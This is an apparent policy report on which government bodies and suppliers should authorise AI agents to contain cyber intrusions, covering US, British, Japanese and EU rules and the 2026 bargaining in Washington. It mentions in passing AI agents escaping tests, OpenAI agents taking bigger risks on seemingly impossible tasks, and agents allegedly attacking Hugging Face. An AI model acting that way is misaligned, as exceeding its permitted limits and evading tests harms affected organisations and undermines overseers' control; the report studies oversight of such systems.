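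In an emergency, the secretary can order an agency to take any lawful action to protect a threatened system. In 2015, Congress also allowed the secretary to use centrally run blocking tools on agencies' traffic if a directive would be too slow to stop an imminent threat. The secretary first had to determine that the threat outweighed the likely harm from blocking, much the same comparison as in the basic rule for when to act, and had to notify the agency. But Congress barred the secretary from delegating the decision, so officials might have to reach a cabinet member in the middle of the night before they could use the power.

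### American defence and intelligence

CISA's directives don't cover national security systems, which include those used for intelligence and military command. The U.S. Code makes the head of each agency that runs such a system responsible for protecting it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, adds rules for AI. It keeps commanders, directors and agency heads at every level of command "responsible and accountable" for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The passage doesn't mention outages, so the older security duties still have to cover those. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct them as needed. A human on the loop, who supervises the system without approving each action, would satisfy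 that definition.

Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging weapons policy at the Pentagon, welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on a human chain of command and finds more continuity than change from the Biden-era policy. But he warns that such accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he doubts that this White House has earned that trust. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil-liberties group EPIC is harsher, accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

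The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a policy, with a classified annex, for AI in national security systems. Some of the rules on who may approve what could therefore be secret.

The Pentagon had the same 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and three to approve them again before use. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that, when the department issued this version, an official said the original 2012 directive had also left them out and pointed to other policies.

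Applying the directive to cyber defence might change less than its critics hope. The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review if they defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. An operator must supervise the weapon, and its targets must be objects, not people. The Pentagon therefore already accepts a human on the loop for missile defence. A similar exemption would be reasonable for an agent that isolates servers during a fast intrusion.

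The deadline for the update passed without a public announcement. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton (2026) were still describing the existing review in *Winning by the Rules*. They point out that testing a system can take longer than its developer needs to produce the next version. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. Senator Gallego (2026), by contrast, questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks to American troops.

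### Britain, Japan and the European Union

A British department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money and manages risk. Under the accounting officer, a member of the board usually oversees information risk, and individual systems have their own owners. The minister answers to Parliament for the department as a whole.

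If a minister wants to do something the accounting officer considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the officer can ask for a written direction. The minister then takes responsibility for the decision, and the department normally publishes the direction. If a minister wanted an AI agent to start isolating machines across the benefits system before anyone had tested it there, a written direction would record that the minister had accepted the risk. The procedure works only if the accounting officer understands the risk well enough to object.

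The NCSC advises departments but lacks a power like CISA's to issue binding directives. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, included a power for ministers to direct regulated infrastructure operators on national security grounds. Britain therefore gives the power to compel to ministers, who would presumably rely on the NCSC for advice on when to use it.

British intelligence agencies need outside approval to hack into equipment to obtain information. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. In urgent cases, the commissioner can review the warrant up to three working days after it is issued.

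Japan adopted a similar idea for cyber defence in May 2025, when its parliament passed laws allowing police and the armed forces to enter and neutralise servers used in serious attacks. They normally need advance approval from a new independent commission, whose members the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. If there is no time to get approval, they can act and notify the commission afterwards. They must also consult the foreign minister about servers abroad.

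The commission's influence will probably depend on how often officials use the exception for urgent cases. If most attacks unfold in under an hour, officials could treat almost every case as urgent, and the commission would only review operations afterwards. Those reviews might still be worthwhile, because the commission could notice that officials kept misidentifying servers and insist on stricter limits for the next operation. The arrangement covers only operations on other people's computers, so a Japanese ministry doesn't need the commission's permission to isolate its own server.

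The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the EU's cyber agency can't order a ministry to disconnect anything. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. So an intelligence service and a hospital could run the same containment agent under quite different rules.

The hospital would have more obligations. NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, requires the management of important organisations to approve their security measures, and managers can be liable for breaches of the rules. The AI Act's strictest requirements, including human oversight, cover AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as power and water. But an explanatory passage in the Act says that components intended solely for cyber security shouldn't count as safety components.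 An agent that could disconnect a grid controller might be exempt from the rules for high-risk AI because its purpose is cyber defence.

In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue that Europe's approach to autonomous cyber operations has a governance gap, and call for real-time monitoring and investment in AI defences. This is harder to achieve through EU law because the national-security exemption lets governments keep the most sensitive systems outside it.

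### Acting outside one's own network

Governments usually require more senior approval before anyone acts on a system that belongs to somebody else.

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum of 12 August, creates a programme in which vetted American companies spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers on the government's behalf. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing. They can't approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure somebody, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded the approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it.

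Under American rules, authority therefore rises roughly as follows:

| Action | Who can approve it |
|---|---|
| Isolate an agency's own server | The agency, within the authorising official's approval |
| Order civilian agencies to patch or disconnect a product | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA |
| Break into a foreign criminal group's server under the August programme | Both executive directors, in writing |
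| Carry out an operation likely to kill or to amount to a use of force | Nobody in the programme |

The August memorandum does not exclude AI agents, as Just Security notes. One written approval could cover thousands of actions that an agent chooses for itself. Reviewing a whole operation might work better than approving each command, because people rarely reject individual requests. But the directors would have to judge what the agent might do if the plan failed. OpenAI's agents, for example, took bigger risks when they faced tasks that seemed impossible.

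Just Security suggests dividing that judgement. Senior officials would certify that an AI system is technically fit for the programme, and political leaders would certify that its use is appropriate. Congressional committees would be told about approvals and refusals, and the reasons for them. This would make it harder for politicians to use a technical assessment to avoid responsibility, or for engineers to settle a political question by default.

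Another problem is that, when choosing targets, officials must assume that a criminal group does not belong to a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If they are wrong, an operation that two directors approved as crime-fighting could hit another state. Officials might realise only afterwards how serious the action was and what level of approval it should have had. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* also finds that the memorandum lacks details that will "make or break the effort". The directors had until 11 October to write the operating procedures.

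Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* proposes higher-level approval for the most capable AI agents, those that could run a whole cyber campaign that now takes tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least a million dollars. High-risk offensive operations using these agents would need executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment, as covert action already does. American law requires the president to approve covert action in a written finding.

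This proposal is easier to defend for offence than for containment. A government usually chooses when to begin an offensive operation, so waiting a day for approval does little harm. When it is containing an intruder in a ministry's network, the intruder sets the timetable. Offence and containment overlap when the fastest way to stop an attack is to disable the server that controls it.

In an article for the think tank CEPA, Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's national cyber agency, bases the authority to act on who controls the system. A company that hosts an AI agent could take narrow, reversible steps that the government had authorised in advance, such as suspending the agent or revoking its access. Anyone entering an adversary's or another country's systems would need government authorisation. This rule is fairly easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how much harm an action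 could do, since a hosting company that suspends an agent on its own servers could leave a hundred hospitals undefended.

### The supplier's hold on the system

Formal authority is of little use if somebody else can switch the agent off. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon moved to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

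Neither limit would have stopped an agent from defending a government network. But a supplier could use the same kind of contract term to forbid its agent from shutting down hospital equipment without human approval. Such a term might be wise if the supplier knew that the model often misread that equipment. The Pentagon's objection would still apply, because a private company would be restricting lawful decisions by people who answer to an elected government. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, observes in the joint assessment with Horowitz that the dispute left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set such limits.

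NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

This rule protects an agency from losing its defences during a contract dispute, but it could also slow down an urgent repair. If a similar rule had applied to CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, the need for government approval might have stopped the update, but it might also have delayed its withdrawal. The memorandum doesn't define a material modification, and an agency could easily treat a new model as material while letting through small updates like CrowdStrike's. The government could approve certain emergency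 steps in advance, such as returning to the previous version, provided the supplier informs the agency at once.

On 12 June, a week after the president signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

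Nineteen days is a long time to go without a model that a defence depends on. Suppose a British hospital had relied on the model to contain intrusions at night and no longer had staff on duty then. Without it, an alert at midnight would wait eight hours for a person. If attacks took an hour on average, more than 99.9% would finish before anyone responded. The hospital's managers and the minister might have had full authority under British law to delegate containment to the model, but they had no authority to keep it running.

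Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading AI developer protect themselves by negotiating guarantees of access, running models on computers they control, sharing capacity with neighbours and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it independently, so the supplier can't recall it. A British and American assessment in July suggests the reserve would be less capable. On a 32-step simulated company network, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The assessment tested attack, so it gives only a rough idea of how well the model would defend. Relying on a Chinese model would also be politically difficult for many of the governments that might need it.

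Woodward and Rogoyski also acknowledge that the danger is mostly in the future, since basic security failings still explain most successful intrusions. A hospital that uses AI only to summarise threat reports could cope for nineteen days. The danger grows as the hospital delegates more tasks to AI and employs fewer staff.

### Five candidates for the decision

The decision can mean approving one action during an attack or setting the pre-authorised limits beforehand. Some bodies are suited to only one of these. They also know different parts of the calculation of when to act:

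| Candidate | What it knows best | Can it decide during an attack? | What it stands to lose | Who holds it to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | The cost of an outage and how long a review takes | Yes, if staff are on duty | Its own services, but only part of the wider harm | Ministers, auditors and courts |
| Central cyber agency | Attackers' methods and speed | Sometimes | Its reputation | Ministers and the legislature |
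| Minister or president | Which losses the government is prepared to defend in public | Only in a few major cases | Office and public support | Voters and the legislature |
| Legislature or independent body | The interests of people outside the government | A legislature can't; a small body sometimes can | Little directly | Voters for a legislature; the law and the legislature for a body |
| Supplier | How the model fails | Yes, if it hosts the agent | Contracts and possible damages | Customers, regulators and courts |

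Existing American and British arrangements start with the system owner because owners know their systems and answer for the results. A hospital's staff know which ward relies on a server and when they can restart it. They can rehearse the recovery, and managers will hear from patients if they get the decision wrong. But owners bear only part of the harm when an attack spreads, and many lack the skill to judge an AI agent. If the decision is left to them, the least prepared, like the NHS trusts before WannaCry, may delegate to an agent carelessly or never consider delegating.

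If forty departments run the same AI agent and each suffers one odd outage, only a central agency that sees all forty outages can recognise them as a correlated failure. It can also pool the departments' records to estimate how often the agent is wrong. However, if the agency directs all forty departments, one mistaken order to disconnect a product could close services in all of them, and the agency may not know which services people need that day. It also needs enough staff, which is already a concern at CISA after its cuts.

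Choosing between late benefit payments and stolen medical records is a political judgement, which favours giving the authority to a minister or president. Voters can remove politicians who get it badly wrong, and a minister can compel departments that would otherwise protect their own services. But a minister can't realistically rule on individual actions. If 1,000 offices each referred one case a day, spending one minute on each would take almost 17 hours. Most ministers would also depend on officials and suppliers to explain what an agent might do. If a system is secret, voters may never learn that a decision was made.

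Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits on AI in national security, because a statute would make the executive's promises more credible. The Senate Armed Services Committee took a step towards this in June, when it approved a draft law that would make the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require ways for people to intervene, records of how systems select targets, and a register of failures and near misses. It concerns the use of force, so it might not cover a defensive agent that isolates a server. But a similar register for defensive agents would give governments the error rates they lack.

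Legislation changes more slowly than the technology. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that leading models can complete would grow nearly sixfold between one annual defence bill and the next. A legislature would do better to decide who sets the limits and what they must report than to list permitted actions. Enforcement also costs money. The Senate draft would give the Pentagon's testing office more work, while the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

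An independent body could revise limits more often, its members could see secret evidence, and unlike a department, it would have no service of its own to protect. But its members wouldn't suffer from an outage or a successful attack, and they might approve nearly everything if they received a large number of requests. Japan's commission and Britain's judicial commissioners review planned intrusions into other people's equipment, which are probably far rarer than alerts on a ministry's network. Their example supports independent review of an agent's limits more than review of each containment.

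Suppliers have the technical knowledge and can act quickly. Baldoni recounts that hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft detected destructive software aimed at Ukrainian networks, alerted the government and sent out new protections through its security product. Waiting for each Ukrainian organisation to approve the change could have delayed the protections until it was too late. Yet a supplier profits from wider use of its product, and one faulty update can reach every customer. A supplier also has no mandate to decide which organisations' services the public should lose.

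Courts can hold suppliers to account, but only after harm has occurred. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged attacks by its agents, including the Hugging Face intrusion. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state alleges the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A judgment might change how companies test models, but it could take years.

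Dividing the decision among these bodies would combine their knowledge but could make it harder to establish who was responsible. Suppose a central agency orders faster containment, a hospital sets the limits, and a supplier changes the model the night before the model disconnects the wrong system. For each action, the hospital's records would need to show which order, limits and model version applied, and who had approved each. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not under what legal authority, whether anyone had validly granted that authority, or who is responsible. They cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated calculations to pursue welfare recipients for debts, as an example of the harm automation can do at scale without adequate legal control.

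## How the choice has been bargained over inside governments

Officials with legal authority to accept a risk rarely decide alone. They bargain with colleagues who control budgets, technical staff or access to a minister or president, and can reach a result none of them would have chosen. The best-documented bargaining took place in Washington in 2026, over how to respond to AI models that are good at hacking. That bargaining mostly concerned who would test new models and prepare for attacks, so it is only indirect evidence of how governments will decide what an AI agent may do on a live network.

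### Three ideas from political science

Graham Allison's article "Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis" (1969), later expanded into the book *Essence of Decision* (1971), treats many government decisions as the outcome of bargaining among officials with different jobs. Officials' goals tend to depend on their jobs, because a job determines which problems they hear about and which failures they answer for. The head of a department that runs a benefits system can therefore be expected to worry more about outages than the head of the central cyber agency, whoever holds either job. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that a president appoints these officials and chooses which of them to listen to, so the president's beliefs may explain more about decisions than the officials' jobs do.

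Officials also worry about blame. In "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians work harder to avoid blame than to win credit because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood applied this to officials of all kinds in *The Blame Game* (2011) and described how they avoid blame, for example by handing a risky task to another body or following a fixed procedure so that nobody seems to have made a choice. In cyber defence, an official might keep a person in the loop mainly so that somebody else answers for each action, or let an AI agent act under approved limits so that an outage looks like the result of following the rules.

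A third body of work deals with delegation. Economists such as Bengt Holmström, who began writing on the subject in the 1970s, ask when a "principal", who has the right to decide, should leave the choice to somebody who knows more but may want something different. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found in *Delegating Powers* (1999) that Congress gave executive agencies more discretion over complicated subjects, and less when the president belonged to the other party. This suggests that principals delegate more when they are uncertain and less when they distrust whoever would act for them.

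AI complicates this because a powerful new model increases uncertainty about both the attack and the AI agent used to respond to it. Suppose an official has to decide how many machines to isolate during an intrusion, and the harm from a wrong number grows with the square of the error. Without seeing the evidence, the official is typically off by 10 machines, for an average loss of 10², or 100. An AI agent sees the evidence but isolates 6 machines too many on average, and its errors vary around that figure by about 5. Its average loss is 6² + 5², or 61, so the official should delegate. If its errors varied by 9, the loss would be 6² + 9², or 117, and the official should keep the decision. Because uncertainty about the attack favours delegation and uncertainty about the agent counts against it, the theory makes no clear prediction until somebody has measured the agent's errors.

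### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting. Bessent said publicly that the model was "very powerful" and that some banks were better at cyber security than others (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

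Besides worrying about their own networks, the banks had warned that advanced models could endanger the Federal Reserve systems they use to pay one another, according to unnamed people cited in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of its traffic.

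Bessent reportedly thought Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was moving too slowly. The director coordinates cyber policy from the White House but has few independent powers. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, attributed the complaint to two officials and two other people, and reported that Bessent and Cairncross disagreed about who was responsible for what. All four sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they had taken a side.

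In other accounts, Cairncross was more active. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that he held meetings about Mythos with officials and technology leaders. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in government, notes that his office reportedly led much of the drafting of the order that followed.

Meanwhile, officials were fighting over who should test new models. An unnamed person described the contest between Commerce Department officials and national security aides as a knife fight, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in the Washington Post article *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. Cairncross proposed a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, according to Uren (2026) in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*. Commerce already had a testing unit, the Center for AI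 Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In early May NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the unit would examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI took the announcement down within days. According to Gold's sources in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with a planned presidential order.

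The White House's public position was also shifting. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of its National Economic Council, suggested releasing models only after they had been proved safe, "just like an FDA drug" (the FDA approves medicines), Fortune (2026) reported. A day later, the administration was distancing itself from tighter regulation, according to Uren.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives watching. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said the order could endanger America's lead over China.

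The rest of the story relies on unnamed sources. Since the previous evening, Trump had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). An official quoted in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) said Sacks had called without anybody's knowledge and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing. Semafor reported that OpenAI had supported the order, and that its opponents had found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance that Trump would postpone the signing, according to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026).

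Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which would coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm and prioritise them, and help distribute patches. Companies would take part voluntarily, and the Treasury would consult Cairncross, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian agencies. The NSA's director would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a licensing system.

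Accounts conflict over what had changed in the order since May. A leaked draft allowed 90 days of early access instead of 30, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Bessent told a Senate committee that the only difference was a shorter deadline for creating the clearinghouse. Senator Mark Warner called the order "watered-down" and remembered a draft that went beyond voluntary cooperation, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The leaked draft was already voluntary, so Warner may have seen an earlier one. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says Sacks reportedly dropped the objection once the access period was cut to 30 days.

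By mid-July the clearinghouse had a name, Gold Eagle. Stanciuc's *Gold Eagle* (2026) described it as a way to pool reports of flaws, rank them and coordinate fixes. It has no authority to let an AI agent patch or disconnect anything. But if it finds flaws faster, the owners of the affected systems will have more patches to install and more reason to let software install them.

### How well the theories fit

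The table sets out each party's position and whether its office would have led anyone to expect it.

| Party | Position | Evidence | Does the office explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent, Treasury | Act quickly | Public statements and unnamed sources | Yes, because banks were at risk |
| Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Reportedly slower; wanted an intelligence-run testing centre | Mostly unnamed sources | Not obviously |
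| Commerce Department | Keep model testing | Public agreements and unnamed sources | Yes, because it had the testing unit |
| National Economic Council | Hassett suggested approval before release; some officials later backed opponents of the order | Hassett in public, the rest from unnamed sources | Unclear |
| Markwayne Mullin, Homeland Security | Happy for the Treasury to lead | Public testimony | No |
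| Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg | Stop or delay the order | Unnamed sources | They ran no department |

Bessent fits Allison's theory best. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy until a model threatened the banks it looks after. Cairncross fits less well, because Congress created Cairncross's office to deal with this kind of risk, and the testing centre Cairncross proposed would have belonged to somebody else. Mullin oversees CISA, which usually leads on software flaws, but told a House committee that the Treasury should lead because the biggest AI threats were financially motivated.

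Krasner's objection fits this case. The offices people held help to explain who raised the alarm, but not why a former adviser's phone call counted for more than the Treasury secretary's months of work. Trump's choice of whom to listen to and his dislike of regulation explain that better.

Blame avoidance explains only part of the dispute. Agencies competed to test models, even though an agency that approves a dangerous one can expect blame. Perhaps they thought the influence was worth the risk, since a tester's mistakes can stay hidden for months. By contrast, users notice within minutes when an agency wrongly disconnects a service. No agency in these accounts competed for the authority to disconnect services, though it wasn't on offer.

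The theory better explains how agencies act after a failure. When the FBI's staff records were stolen, the bureau removed a contractor, although its own oversight had also failed to catch the missing patch. The June order is consistent with the theory, because an agency that can't forbid a model's release can hardly be blamed for allowing it, but officials who simply disliked regulation would have written the same order.

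The White House's treatment of CAISI suggests that trust can count for more than expertise. The unit had experience testing models and had agreements with the leading developers, but CNN's sources said it was told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reported that the unit was told to pause public reports on models while officials carried out the order. If uncertainty had been the main influence, the White House would probably have relied more on its testers. However, CAISI had only about 30 staff, so doubts about its capacity may also have mattered.

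The order didn't settle who was in charge. It gave Commerce only a consulting role on model testing, but ten days later the department used its older export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A department that loses an argument over AI agents might likewise use the powers it already has over contracts, budgets or networks.

This dispute is an imperfect guide to bargaining over live delegation. The organisations that would suffer the outages hardly appear in accounts of the dispute, but a hospital or benefits department would have much more influence over an agent on its own network, since its staff would have to install the agent and could refuse. The industry's interests would probably differ too. Developers resisted government review of their models, whereas companies selling defensive agents would gain from more delegation. Trump also makes decisions in an unusually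 personal way, so a government with firmer cabinet procedures might have had the same argument without a last-minute reversal.

### The Pentagon's preference for speed

The Pentagon has been more open than most about how much AI risk it will accept. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, told its leaders in a memorandum to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The memorandum covers battle planning, intelligence and office work, but its public text sets no rules for AI agents that defend networks.

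The memorandum changes what officials have to explain. Officials who want to avoid blame normally have reason to wait, because people rarely notice a system that an official didn't approve. Under the memorandum, an official who refuses a request for data from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. The memorandum's list of "blockers" includes problems with the authorisations that officials must sign before a system may operate. Leaders of the main AI projects must report how fast they are deploying, but the memorandum doesn't require separate figures on errors.

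Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object that this rewards fast adoption instead of reliability and weakens the usual checks. They also find no detailed guidance on the laws of armed conflict or on leaving time for congressional oversight. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate among Harvard students. Supporters of the administration's strategy said that falling behind a rival was the greatest danger, so an imperfect plan today was better than a perfect one later. Opponents replied that speed brings no security unless rules, authority and supply chains support it.

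Both sides in that debate argued about the strategy as a whole, but the balance between speed and error differs between systems. In the earlier calculation, a 30% chance of a real attack justified isolating an office server but not a grid controller. War would make a missed attack more harmful, but it could also make an outage more harmful, because a base that wrongly disconnects its own supply system may lose more during fighting than in peacetime. A commander can't tell from the memorandum's general preference for speed which harm would be greater.

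The Pentagon also wants suppliers to make new models available to its users within 30 days of public release. That leaves little time to find rare mistakes. Showing that an agent rarely isolates the wrong server takes about 300 error-free days. If the Pentagon replaced its model every month, it would have to run each new model on at least ten networks at once.

### A task force without the cyber agency

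On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It would consult infrastructure operators, AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that its job was to coordinate the government's dealings with such groups.

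CISA was missing from the announcement of the AI task force, and a month later it was still absent from public discussion of the group. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Officials may have consulted the agency privately, but it had lost about a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed director, so it was in a weak position to demand to be included.

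According to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, the Justice Department created its own AI task force partly to serve as its link to Clayton's. Other departments might do the same to make sure they are represented, and a group meant to simplify coordination could then add another layer to it.

On 17 November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked Clayton to bring in CISA and NIST. Their letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) calls for defensive AI that can "detect and block attacks before they spread". It also asks NIST to write standards that would limit defensive agents' access and permissions and require continuous monitoring. The senators wanted a plan to assign responsibilities to each agency and measure the speed and reliability of fixes. They didn't say who should decide whether an agent may disconnect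 a system, or how much disruption would be acceptable.

Six days later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported that Clayton would also run the National Cyber Director's office until the Senate had considered Kirsten Davies for the job. Having one person do both jobs should reduce quarrels over who coordinates, but the official who should settle disputes between the intelligence agencies and civilian departments now leads one of the sides. If Allison is right, Clayton will tend to be more alert to spying than to outages.

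### Britain's measures of October 2026

Britain's government appeared more united. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced plans jointly with the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the digital department in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government will use frontier models more widely in its own cyber defence, after two pilots helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. The NCSC and the institute are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers will also consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and finding ways to report near misses, in which something went wrong but did little harm.

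Searching for weaknesses is a safer place to start than containment, but the announcement gives no figures for false findings or for services disrupted by fixes. Near-miss reports could supply some of the missing error rates, as long as staff can report mistakes without being punished.

The contrast with Washington may be smaller than it looks. British ministers must defend collective decisions in public, so a joint announcement can hide a dispute that American officials would have leaked. Many of the measures are promises to explore something, which parties can support before they know who will pay for it. The government says it will settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures. The harder bargaining, over how much disruption those operators must accept, is probably still to come.

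### What to expect when governments delegate live actions

The theories and cases suggest three patterns, all inferred from limited evidence. Governments will probably settle on tiered rules, under which an AI agent may isolate an office laptop on its own but needs approval to act on a hospital's records system. Tiers let the central cyber agency claim faster defence while departments keep control of the services they fear losing. CISA's patching deadlines already work this way, and the June order reserves early government testing for the most capable models.

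Tiers alone wouldn't show that bargaining produced them, because the calculation of when to act also gives different limits for different machines. The position of the boundaries is a better test. If politically influential departments get more of their systems exempted than equally critical departments with less influence, bargaining is the likely reason. If the boundaries closely follow measured outage costs and error rates, it probably isn't. A single rule for every system, whether a ban or general permission, would count against the prediction that bargaining produces tiers.

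Limits are also likely to loosen after a breach and tighten after an outage, because officials want to show that they have dealt with the failure the public has just seen. Congress authorised emergency use of central blocking tools in December 2015, six months after the government disclosed a huge theft of federal personnel records. After the attacks of autumn 2026, CISA called for more advance authorisation. CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages after its 2024 outage.

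These examples are easy to pick in hindsight, and some cases are mixed. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their agents after some escaped from tests, but also gave automatic monitors more power to stop them. A fairer test would record every change in an agency's limits and what happened in the months before it. The prediction would fail if agencies loosened limits about as often after outages as after breaches, or changed them mainly when new error figures arrived.

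If the pattern holds, it could make defence worse. Officials see the outages that software causes but few of the break-ins it prevents, so they could keep tightening the limits on agents that do more good than harm. Chismon's remark about directors who shout at their own defenders suggests how strong the pressure to do so could be.

Central agencies will tend to set deadlines and leave system owners to deal with the resulting outages. An agency loses little by setting a deadline, and if an attack follows, it can point out that it told everyone to act. The owner has to explain why the payment system went down. CISA's three-day patching deadline already splits responsibility this way, and the same could happen with containment if a central agency ordered departments to isolate suspect machines within minutes.

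The 2015 law is already a partial exception, because it required the Secretary of Homeland Security to weigh the threat against the likely harm from blocking before using the emergency power. The prediction would be wrong if central agencies commonly set a limit on disruption alongside each deadline, or paid for the outages their orders caused. An early test will come when CISA's patching rules apply in full from 7 December 2026. If CISA readily gives more time to agencies that can show a hurried patch would interrupt a public service, it will be taking on some of the responsibility for outages.
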